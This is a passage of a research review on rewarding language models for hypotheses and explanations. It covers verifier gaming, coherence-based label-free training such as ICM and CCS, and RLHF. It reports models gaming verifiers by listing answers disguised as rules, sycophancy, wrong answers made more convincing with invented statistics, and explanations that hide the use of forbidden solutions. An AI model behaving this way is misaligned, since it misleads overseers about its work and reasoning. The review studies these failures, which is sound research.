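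Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) observed something very close to this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound from westbound ones, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano did this 368 times and GPT-5 four times, while models without this kind of reinforcement learning never did. In one response, GPT-5 disguised the list as a rule by naming a particular car for each train.

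They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. For one copy, the reward depended only on whether the rule gave the right labels. For the other, a program renamed all the trains and cars before checking the rule, so a list of names would fail but a real rule would still work. In the copy trained with the simple check, the reward under that check began to exceed the reward under the renamed check about halfway through training, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero in the copy trained with the renamed check.

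Renaming doesn't carry over easily to GEAR, because the number 2 is not an arbitrary name and a real rule depends on its value. A length penalty, like the parsimony scores for language models, would help when there are many observations to memorize, but with only one to four, a table of them can be as short as the rule. The simplest remedy, as with Sun and Saparov's quality score, is to test hypotheses on held-out observations. This requires no reference hypothesis, and the puzzles already contain extra observations, which He and colleagues used for evaluation but not as a reward. It would also provide the test that Popper's argument requires. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) offers a general correction for flawed automatic checks, but it relies on auditing some responses for correctness, so training would then need labels.

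### Later rewards for diversity and coverage

Models can also game diversity rewards in ordinary text. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model trained on school mathematics problems with a reward for the correct answer and a bonus for diversity. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random text. When the researchers weighted diversity by how closely the response resembled the question, the model added superficially related text instead. The problem went away when a reward model judged the whole response. GEAR compares what programs predict, so padding wouldn't raise the diversity score there, but changing an arbitrary default value does.

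Correctness rewards can also produce diversity if they apply to a whole set of answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trained models to give several answers at once. These models produced nearly twice as many distinct diagnoses as models trained to give one answer, with no loss of correctness. An arbitrary extra diagnosis adds nothing to the reward unless it happens to be right.

In their work on abductive training, Salimi and colleagues rewarded coverage of the evidence instead of coverage of new inputs. Adding only this reward to the correctness reward raised average accuracy by only about half a point in each of the two models they tested. Their full reward, which also scores the direction of the reasoning, raised it by between 2 and 4 points. One of the models also considered more distinct explanations, 1.53 per problem compared with 1.22 before training, although it was not rewarded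 for doing so. Training on correctness alone lowered the figure to 1.16. A language model counted the explanations, and the rewards also relied on a language model's judgement, a circularity that Salimi and colleagues acknowledge.

*DiscoveryRSI* (2026) moves from puzzles to the life sciences, training a model on automated assessments of research hypotheses. After two rounds, the average quality score rose from 4.86 to 5.39, with large gains in falsifiability, which GEAR's coverage is meant to capture. Some outside evidence also supports the hypotheses' quality. In a preliminary assessment, human reviewers rated them above those of GPT-6 Luna for importance and for keeping claims within the evidence. Later published research matched 6.3 per cent of the trained model's hypotheses, the highest rate among the systems compared.

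A varied set of hypotheses is of little use without a way to choose among them, and *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) points out that GEAR has no task that tests this choice. It also found that models which received evidence in stages rarely revised their first hypothesis, the habit Chamberlin warned about. Two other systems use data to choose. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) picks the input whose output is expected to reveal most about which candidate program is right, and requests that output next. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), a language model proposes hypotheses and a statistical test accepts or rejects each one. Without the prompt's instruction to propose something new, the model kept rewording the two or three most obvious patterns, and the system found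 40 to 45 per cent fewer statistically significant hypotheses. The instruction was not a training signal, but a patched table would have gained nothing from it, because every hypothesis still had to pass the test.

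## Training language models on the coherence of their own answers

Unlike GEAR, which rewarded models for hypotheses that disagree with one another, other label-free methods reward agreement. A model answers many questions, and training reinforces the answers that cohere logically, probabilistically or both. In some tests this has worked about as well as training on correct answers, although it looks circular because the model supplies both the answers and the standard for judging them.

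### Early consistency probes

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), an early method that relied on logic alone. As Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, CCS gives a model each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. It then trains a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a score, to give the two versions confident and opposite scores. On ten data sets, CCS did better than just asking the model.

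But properties other than truth also reverse between "Yes" and "No". If the prompt mentions that a character accepts the claim, then "this is what the character thinks" reverses too. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS can pick up the character's opinion instead of the truth. Consistency also doesn't determine which score means "true", since swapping every label leaves the answers just as consistent. Researchers usually pick the direction that gives better results, which requires knowing some correct answers.

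### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added probabilistic coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a set of claims true or false so as to raise

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

ICM measures mutual predictability by giving a pretrained model all the claims but one, with their labels, and taking the probability the model assigns to the remaining claim's label. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the log probabilities. Simple rules determine what counts as a contradiction, for example that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. The weight α was usually 50, and sometimes 20 or 30.

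One of their examples has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. Logically, exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labelings. In two of them, honest conduct is more harmless in one pair and dishonest conduct is more harmless in the other, so knowing the answer to one pair doesn't help much in predicting the other. In the remaining two, either honest conduct is more harmless in both pairs or dishonest conduct is. Both of these labelings are logically consistent, but a model that has learned from ordinary text what "harmless" means gives the honest one a higher probability.

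Giving every claim the same label is an easy way to score well on mutual predictability. Suppose there are 100 claims, and a model that has seen 99 of them labeled "true" gives the remaining one a 99 per cent chance of being true. The logarithms for all 100 claims then add up to about −1. If the labels were all correct and the model gave each a probability of 80 per cent, the sum would be about −22. The penalty for contradictions doesn't outweigh this difference. If the claims form 50 contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each pair from both sides, labeling everything true subtracts 100 points. With α at 50, the total is about −150 for the uniform labels and −1,116 for the correct ones.

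Wen and colleagues found that raising the score still left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly. The search starts with about eight randomly labeled claims. At each step, it picks a claim and gives it the label the model considers most likely, given the claims already labeled. If the new label creates a contradiction, the search tries every consistent pair of labels for the two conflicting claims and keeps the best. It accepts the change if the score rises. It may also accept a change that lowers the score, but this is less likely later in the search and when the drop is large. This method, called simulated annealing, can undo early mistakes. Accuracy fell only moderately even when all the starting labels were wrong.

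The logical rules matter more for some tasks than for others. Without them, the search nearly always ended with every example labeled the same when the task was to compare pairs of replies, but rarely did on questions about common misconceptions.

### Matching correct labels

After the search, Wen and colleagues trained the model on its own labels. They tested the method on four tasks: checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote.

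| Source of the labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Author's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 78.1% | 92.0% | none | 80.5% |
| One human annotator | not tested | not tested | 65.5% | not listed |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% | 77.0% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% | 79.7% |
| CCS probe | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% | not tested |

Models trained on ICM's labels scored within about a point of models trained on correct labels. On the gender task, human annotators were right only 60 per cent of the time, so a model trained to copy them would have learned their mistakes.

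They also used a faster version of ICM to build a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labeled which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the assistant. A reward model based on Anthropic's larger Claude 4 Opus gave this assistant the same average score as one trained with human labels. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Their earlier blog post, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, reported that an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. Other models judged both comparisons.

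Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and always labeled that poem as better. ICM had to label the pairs without being given this rule, and it did no better than chance. There are many coherent ways to rank poems, and nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favors those that mention the sun. Coherence can therefore make a model apply a standard consistently, but somebody still has to specify the standard, either in words the model understands or with examples.

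### Coherence as a description length

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, offers an explanation of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as their joint probability, computed one answer at a time, so the most coherent set has the shortest description.

In one of their examples, a model has to say which sauce it uses for burgers and which for fries. It gives mayonnaise for both a probability of 30 per cent and splits the other 70 per cent evenly among four pairs without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. If the model answers each question separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35 per cent to 30, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mustard with ketchup has a joint probability of only 17.5 per cent, so mayonnaise for both is the most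 coherent pair.

Mayonnaise for both takes 1.7 bits to describe, and mustard with ketchup takes 2.5. The pretrained model defines the code, so the code contains whatever assumptions the model learned from its training text, including mistaken ones.

ICM's score is slightly different because it measures how well each answer can be predicted from all the others, not only from the earlier ones. It ignores how probable the whole pattern is. Suppose the model gave mayonnaise for both a probability of only 1 per cent and split the rest evenly among the other four pairs. Either mayonnaise answer would still predict the other with certainty, so mutual predictability would rank that pair first, even though its joint probability is the lowest. Mutual predictability therefore has some of the conspiracy theorist's weakness, because it can favour answers that fit together but are improbable as a whole.

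Joint probability doesn't solve the problem of uniform labels, though. If a model gradually learns from the earlier labels that the next one will be "true", encoding a hundred "true" labels might take only about 7 bits. Encoding the correct labels would take 32 bits if the model gave each one a probability of 80 per cent.

Qiu and colleagues also prove a theorem about learning from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. The learner picks the answers that maximize accuracy on the labeled examples minus a penalty for description length. The theorem guarantees a minimum accuracy with high probability. This minimum is highest when description length is measured with a code based on the distribution closest to the one that produced the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation to that true distribution.

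This is an argument for using a pretrained model to define the code. As Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that coherence prevents overfitting better than other methods do. The theorem concerns a worst-case minimum, another method could do better on typical problems, and they didn't compare methods directly. The minimum can also be very low. If the true answers take 100 bits to describe, a related bound in the same paper guarantees nothing with fewer than about 410 labeled examples, and it takes about 41,000 to guarantee 90 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence.

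The theorem also assumes that the objective includes accuracy on labeled examples, but ICM's objective doesn't. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretrained model makes up for this because it already reflects its pretraining data. They support the conjecture with an informal argument rather than a proof.

### Too much agreement

In their own experiments, raising coherence improved accuracy but was unstable. They had a small Llama model answer 100 school mathematics problems, then repeatedly answer some of them again while shown its answers to others. Some early runs collapsed into a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. To prevent this, they drew half of the new answers from the model's original distribution. Average accuracy then rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent over 40 rounds. On separate test problems, it rose from about 30 to 40 per cent.

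The runs' best scores averaged 45.9 per cent and usually came about halfway through. Some of the ten-point difference is luck, since the highest of 40 noisy scores tends to overstate accuracy, but the difference also suggests that many runs went on too long. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early, which requires some way to measure accuracy.

A model's answers can also converge in style. Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 science questions and 4 from people in emotional distress, and had it revise its answers for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers drifted toward the style of the emotional ones, which changed little. The model eventually described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike and so easier to predict from one another. The researchers chose this set of questions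 partly because it showed the effect most clearly.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied a wider family of rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. In a common version, the model answers a question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches its most common one. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method they tried. The timing of the drop depended more on the model's initial tendencies than on the design of the reward. Training on small data sets avoided the drop.

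Part of the reason is that all the questions share one set of parameters, so training on one question also changes the answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that removing a shared direction of change prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. Larger training sets made collapse more likely, although confident models never collapsed. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model answered 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each and ended up giving the same letter for most of them. A model that always answers C is perfectly self-consistent, much like one that labels every claim true.

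### Simpler methods and a failed replication

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, asked which parts of ICM produce the gains. The team included Qiu and Fabien Roger, one of ICM's developers. They compared ICM's results with few-shot prompting, which puts a few labeled examples before each new question. In one version, the example labels were random. In another, the model labeled some examples, and the researchers corrected any contradictions and put these examples in the prompt for the next batch.

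| Method | Share of the gap closed by prompting | Share closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| The model's own labels, made consistent and reused | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The gap is the difference in performance between a model given no examples and one given correct labels, and the ranges cover different tasks. In the first row, the model was fine-tuned on labels it had produced after seeing randomly labeled examples. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example brought the model within a point of the best result with correct labels. On GSM8K, the model scored about 61 per cent with random labels and about 68 per cent with correct ones.

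Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, but they help because the examples show the model what kind of task it is doing and how to reply. Much of the improvement ICM seemed to get from coherence was therefore available without it. The rest came mostly from reusing the model's own labels and removing contradictions, both of which arguably make the labels more coherent. So the experiment is stronger evidence against the need for ICM's elaborate search than against the value of coherence.

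Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. They ran the published code on Alpaca with settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46, slightly worse than guessing, before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65 per cent and fell to 60. Other researchers told them of similar problems. ICM is intended for tasks without correct labels, so its users could not measure accuracy to decide when to stop. The search is also slow, because checking each new label requires recalculating the probabilities of all the others. Labeling 256 examples took hours on four high-end processors.

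Two of the original results are also weaker than they look. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule leaked information from the answer key by requiring all the answers to a question that were actually true to share one label and all the false ones to share the other. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about Europe's largest city that isn't a capital, so a model that can identify only Rome as wrong gets the other three right as well. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the model scored about 75 per cent with no examples, against 78 per cent with correct ones. ICM's 80 per cent still beats the human annotators, but the model could already do the task nearly as well without examples. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference from the original figures.

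With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points. The label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50 and 55 per cent. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM with the larger training set.

### Whether coherence adds knowledge

The results with larger training sets suggest that a few thousand correct labels mainly show a model which of its abilities to use, and a label-free method can do that almost as well. Tens of thousands of correct labels probably teach it something new that it can't learn from its own labels. The Claude reward models fit this pattern. On two difficult sets of comparisons, nearly all of them performed at chance, but the one based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66 per cent. Its ICM counterpart couldn't learn whatever the human labels taught because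 it was trained without them.

He and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in theory. They show that rewards for confidence or self-agreement sharpen preferences a model already has. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40 per cent of the time and each of two wrong answers 30 per cent of the time. Rewarding the most common answer will push the right one toward 100 per cent. If the model instead gives a single wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, the same reward will push the right one toward zero. Unless learning carries over from one question to another, this training can't do better than a majority vote among the model's original answers.

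Wen and colleagues also found support for this when they compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random. ICM's labels always gave better results when used as examples in a prompt. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's understanding of the task, so even the mistakes would fit that understanding.

Still, consistency can lead a model to correct answers it wouldn't otherwise give. Suppose it assigns one answer to a question a 95 per cent probability of being true and another 60 per cent, when at most one can be true. If we treat these as independent judgments and rule out the case in which both are true, the probabilities become 88 and 7 per cent. The model no longer accepts the second answer, even though it was given no new fact. This depends on the stronger belief being right, because if the second answer is true, the model has given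 up a correct answer.

Qiu and colleagues hope this process can do much more. They point out that special relativity came from a conflict between the fixed speed of light and the accepted account of fast-moving objects, and suggest that a reasoning model could make similar discoveries by looking for conflicts across its training data. No experiment so far has come close to producing such a discovery.

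Agreement among different models might bring in outside information, much as independent witnesses add more than copies of one witness. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared three rewards for training a small model on mathematics. The model improved by 4.5 points when rewarded for matching the consensus of other models, 1.5 when rewarded for matching its own most common answer, and 5.5 when rewarded for matching the correct answer. But for a 7-billion-parameter model, matching its own most common answer worked about as well (9.0 points) as matching the consensus of other models (8.5 points). So the benefit of using other models isn't yet well established.

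More coherent models tend to be more accurate. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns and calculated how much a gambler could be sure to win by betting against them. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges of returns, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833, so a gambler could buy bets on the two ranges separately, sell a bet on the combined range, and profit whatever the return. Models that allowed smaller sure profits tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

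They suggest using the sure profit as a training penalty, which would need no record of what the stocks did. The correlation is weak evidence that this would improve forecasts, since more capable models may be better at both coherence and forecasting. As they note, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent. A model could also avoid the penalty by giving the same probabilities for every stock, without looking at the data.

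### When the false answer is more coherent

Philosophers have proved that coherence can't guarantee truth, so the practical question is how often a model's false beliefs fit together better than the true ones. Qiu and colleagues expect this to be uncommon, because pretraining data contains so much that is true. They also argue that lies are hard to keep consistent across many related topics.

They tested the second idea with groups of about five difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to some groups and deliberately misleading ones to others. When a model of only 0.6 billion parameters scored the solutions directly, it gave the misleading ones higher probability. But the honest ones scored higher on how much the solutions in a group helped predict one another, which is the log-ratio that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call co-explanation. The result is encouraging because the small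 model probably couldn't follow the mathematics. However, GPT-5 was only instructed to mislead, not trained to get past this check.

Qiu and colleagues' condition for success is that the model gives the true set of answers a higher probability than an average set it would produce. The true set can meet this condition without being the most probable. Suppose the model gives the true set a probability of 30 per cent, one false set 40 per cent, and thirty others 1 per cent each. The true set is much more probable than average, but a search for the most coherent set will still choose the one at 40 per cent. They leave open whether the truth is generally the most coherent set.

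Popular misconceptions are a plausible source of false answers of this kind, because labels based on what most people believe could be as predictable as labels based on what is true. ICM's 91 per cent on TruthfulQA isn't good evidence that models label such claims by truth rather than popular belief, because the consistency rule leaked the answer key.

Canavan and colleagues tested for the problem more directly, though with CCS and other methods instead of ICM. One of these methods reuses a model's own labels, which takes less compute than ICM and is about as accurate. They took pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and added a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The note probably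 had a larger effect because models are more sensitive to people's opinions than to punctuation.

In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy. Sorting the statements by political leaning is also coherent, and apparently easier for the model. Methods trained on correct labels for a simpler task had the same problem, so it isn't specific to training on coherence.

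Training can also strengthen a model's existing faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave models several kinds of bad behavior and then applied seven methods that reward consistency, though not ICM. Reward hacking, or gaming the score, became less common in 63 per cent of runs. Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, became less common in only 25 per cent.

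They think the difference lies in how coherent the two behaviors are. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas the reward hacks varied widely. In a control run, models trained on their own replies without any selection or revision did not become more sycophantic on average, so the consistency methods seem to be responsible. The effect was about 20 percentage points in a base model but close to zero in versions that had already had ordinary training on human feedback. It therefore depends heavily on the starting point, as in He and colleagues' theory.

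A reward for coherence also doesn't specify which of two conflicting things should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that the rules they state predict what they do. If a model says it refuses a certain kind of request but complies, training can raise the reward by making it start refusing or by making it stop claiming to refuse, and only the first change makes the model safer.

These methods are meant for questions people can't answer, so in actual use nobody would have the correct answers that exposed the failures in these tests. Canavan and colleagues tried to fix the failures by combining many different probes and by adding correct labels from an easier task. Each helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably. The methods' confidence was not a useful warning either, because when the questions included political opinions with no correct answer, confidence was about as high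 for those labels as for the mathematics labels.

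## Rewarding the explanations that people and judge models prefer

Training a model on people's preferences is more common than training it on the coherence of its own answers, which involves no outside judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher.

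When people or judge models rate explanations, the designer doesn't need a formula for simplicity or unification, because raters apply their own standards. But the reward model learns whatever affects the ratings, whether or not it is related to truth. Psychological experiments suggest that ratings of explanations would teach a model to pay some attention to probability, to favor (sometimes too strongly) explanations that leave few causes unexplained, and to add technical detail that explains nothing.

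### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one each. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96 per cent found the single disease the most satisfying explanation. This may have been good reasoning, since having one rare disease is usually more probable than having two.

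In a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 268 had the second disease and 280 had the third. If the second and third diseases are independent, about 268 × 280 / 750 = 100 aliens have both, so the pair is twice as probable as the single disease. Yet 67 per cent of the students chose the single disease. A third experiment showed 108 students the aliens in batches on a screen instead of giving totals.

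| Odds, one disease to two | Probability of the single disease | Chose it, given totals | Chose it, shown the aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

The students responded to the odds. Lombrozo estimates that, when given totals, they chose as if the single disease were initially about four times as probable as the pair, which amounts to a two-bit bonus for the single disease. In her 2016 review of this research, *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, she notes that most people chose the pair only once it was ten times as probable as the single disease.

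Students who chose the single disease also tended to remember it as more common than it was. At odds of 1 to 2, they recalled on average that 19 per cent of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair recalled 8 per cent. The true figure was 7 per cent.

RLHF could make this bias worse. At odds of 1 to 2, the students' choices would be right about 44 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on those choices would score the single disease higher, because most students preferred it. A language model trained hard enough on that score would choose the single disease every time and be right only a third of the time.

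Telling people how common the pair of diseases was largely removed their preference for the single disease, and it helped more than asking them to think about probability. In Lombrozo's fourth experiment, the pair was one and a half times as probable as the single disease. Among students told how many aliens had both diseases, only 17 per cent chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent at the same odds in the second experiment. Other students didn't get this figure but had to pick the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one. Of these, 46 per cent chose the single disease, and the drop from 61 per cent was small enough to be chance.

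### Counting unexplained causes

Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), asked what people count when they judge how simple a causal explanation is. Suppose a patient is tired and losing weight. One explanation is that the patient has insomnia and a poor appetite, which arose separately. Another is that depression caused the insomnia and the poor appetite. The explanation with depression has three causes instead of two, but it leaves only one of them unexplained.

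In four experiments, mostly with invented diseases, people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes, not fewer causes in total. The preference weakened but didn't disappear when the evidence favored a competing explanation. The first experiment was small, with 36 people left after about half of those recruited failed reading checks, but the later ones supported the same conclusion.

This preference is closer to Friedman's account of unification, which counts the phenomena people must accept as given, than to most parsimony scores for language models. IBE-Eval, for example, counts new nouns, so it would penalize an explanation for mentioning depression. Human ratings may therefore measure this kind of parsimony better than an automatic count.

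### Satisfying and probable

People can find an explanation satisfying without thinking it probable, so it matters whether raters are asked to judge satisfaction or probability. *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022) reports two studies of 233 adults each, using similar alien diseases. Some participants rated how probable each explanation was and others rated how satisfying it was, on 100-point scales.

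In the first study, participants estimated how common the diseases were and how reliably they caused the symptoms. In the second, the researchers supplied these figures, taken from the first group's estimates. The table gives the advantage of the simpler explanation after the researchers controlled for these figures statistically.

| Rating | Participants estimated the figures | Researchers supplied the figures |
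|---|---|---|
| How probable | 28 points | 13 points |
| How satisfying | 28 points | 24 points |

Giving people the figures halved the effect of simplicity on their probability judgments but made no clear difference to satisfaction. People seem to prefer simple explanations partly as a shortcut when probabilities are hard to work out, as Lipton suggested, and partly for other reasons. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suggest that simple explanations may be easier to process or more pleasing.

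A designer who wants true explanations should therefore ask raters how probable an explanation is and give them any available figures. Even then, a 13-point advantage remained. If the designer also rewards simplicity separately, the model gets credit for it twice, the kind of imbalance that Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe in human reasoning.

### Mechanisms, jargon and exceptions

People don't always prefer the simpler explanation. For *Evaluating Everyday Explanations* (2017), Zemla, Sloman and colleagues collected answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language, and from other websites. Simplicity did not predict which answers people rated highly. People preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms, perhaps because enough causes make an outcome seem inevitable.

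The preference for simple explanations also depends on how causes and effects are connected. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They strongly preferred one cause to two when there were two independent effects. The preference was modest when there was one effect and the two causes had to act together, and it reversed in another causal arrangement. A reward model would therefore learn a different preference from disease puzzles than from questions about how a refrigerator works, and it might apply that preference to problems it doesn't suit.

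Some additions make an explanation more appealing without improving it. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings with either good explanations or bad, circular ones. Some explanations also included a logically irrelevant statement about the brain. Ordinary adults, students in a neuroscience course and neuroscience experts all rated the good explanations above the bad ones. But the ordinary adults and students found explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant statement, especially when the explanation was bad. The experts did not share this preference.

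Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found the effect again in four experiments with 385 students. Adding brain scans to the text made no further difference. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found that irrelevant information from a more basic science has a similar appeal in other fields. A language model can easily add this kind of jargon to any answer, and a reward based on nonexpert ratings would encourage it to do so.

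Looking for explanations can also affect what people learn. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had people learn categories in which a pattern held for most items but not all. Learners who had to explain why items belonged to their categories looked for a broad pattern, which made it harder to learn the exceptions. But explaining often helps. In a study described in Lombrozo's review, eighth-grade students who explained a text on the circulatory system to themselves did better on a later test than students who read it twice, even though their explanations were often wrong. Explaining seems to help when there is a general pattern to find, but it seems to hurt when the exceptions matter.

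### Human feedback and convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human judgments makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Then 35 readers judged the story answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 programming students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

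For the stories, the researchers used one reward model trained on general chat preferences and another trained on judgments of arguments about stories. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
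|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. When the reward came from judgments of arguments, readers misjudged 58.5 per cent of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training and tested them slightly more, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result for programs.

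Before training, the story model's wrong answers were often easy to spot, for example because it defended answer A at first and answer B at the end. After training, the model was no more accurate, but its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented statistics or subtle causal errors. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass.

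In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the story experiments. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. The language model received only the beginning of the story, and GPT-4o judged that about 87 per cent of these shortened stories didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

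A later repeat of the chat-preference experiment used the full stories and a newer model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52 to 50.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests doesn't quite support this. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the original decline must also have depended on something else they changed. They also didn't repeat the human study, so their results don't show whether the improved model's remaining mistakes were more convincing.

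Wen and colleagues reply, in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that many developers can't afford to train on long texts and that real raters don't have time to check a long source for every answer. Chandna and colleagues point out that human judges in the earlier work had other aids, and that the 2024 paper doesn't mention these restrictions. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut off because they were too long, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this and related problems explained most of the effect on programs.

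The 2024 figures for stories are therefore a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF. They are more relevant to explanations that raters can't check, such as new scientific hypotheses, where a judge may also have only the argument to judge by. Even the critics accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

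### Explanations that hide how the answer was reached

Even a judge who knows the right answer can't tell from an explanation whether it describes how the model reached its answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated* (April 2025), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov studied how this affects training. They gave a model algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. In another task, the model had to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone such as a toolmaker, without relying on stereotypes about the profession.

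An 8-billion-parameter model used the forbidden information in both tasks. In algebra, having the solution raised its accuracy by 18 points, but its explanations almost never disclosed using it. Reward models made this worse by scoring correct answers lower when the explanation did disclose it.

Ferreira and colleagues then had a reward model pick the best of 16 responses. In algebra, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, and the share of responses that mentioned using the book fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. Much of the gain in accuracy probably came from picking better mathematics, since the advantage of having the solution shrank slightly. The pronoun task is clearer evidence of harm. The share of stereotyped choices rose from 56.7 to 72.4 per cent, and the effect of naming the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points.

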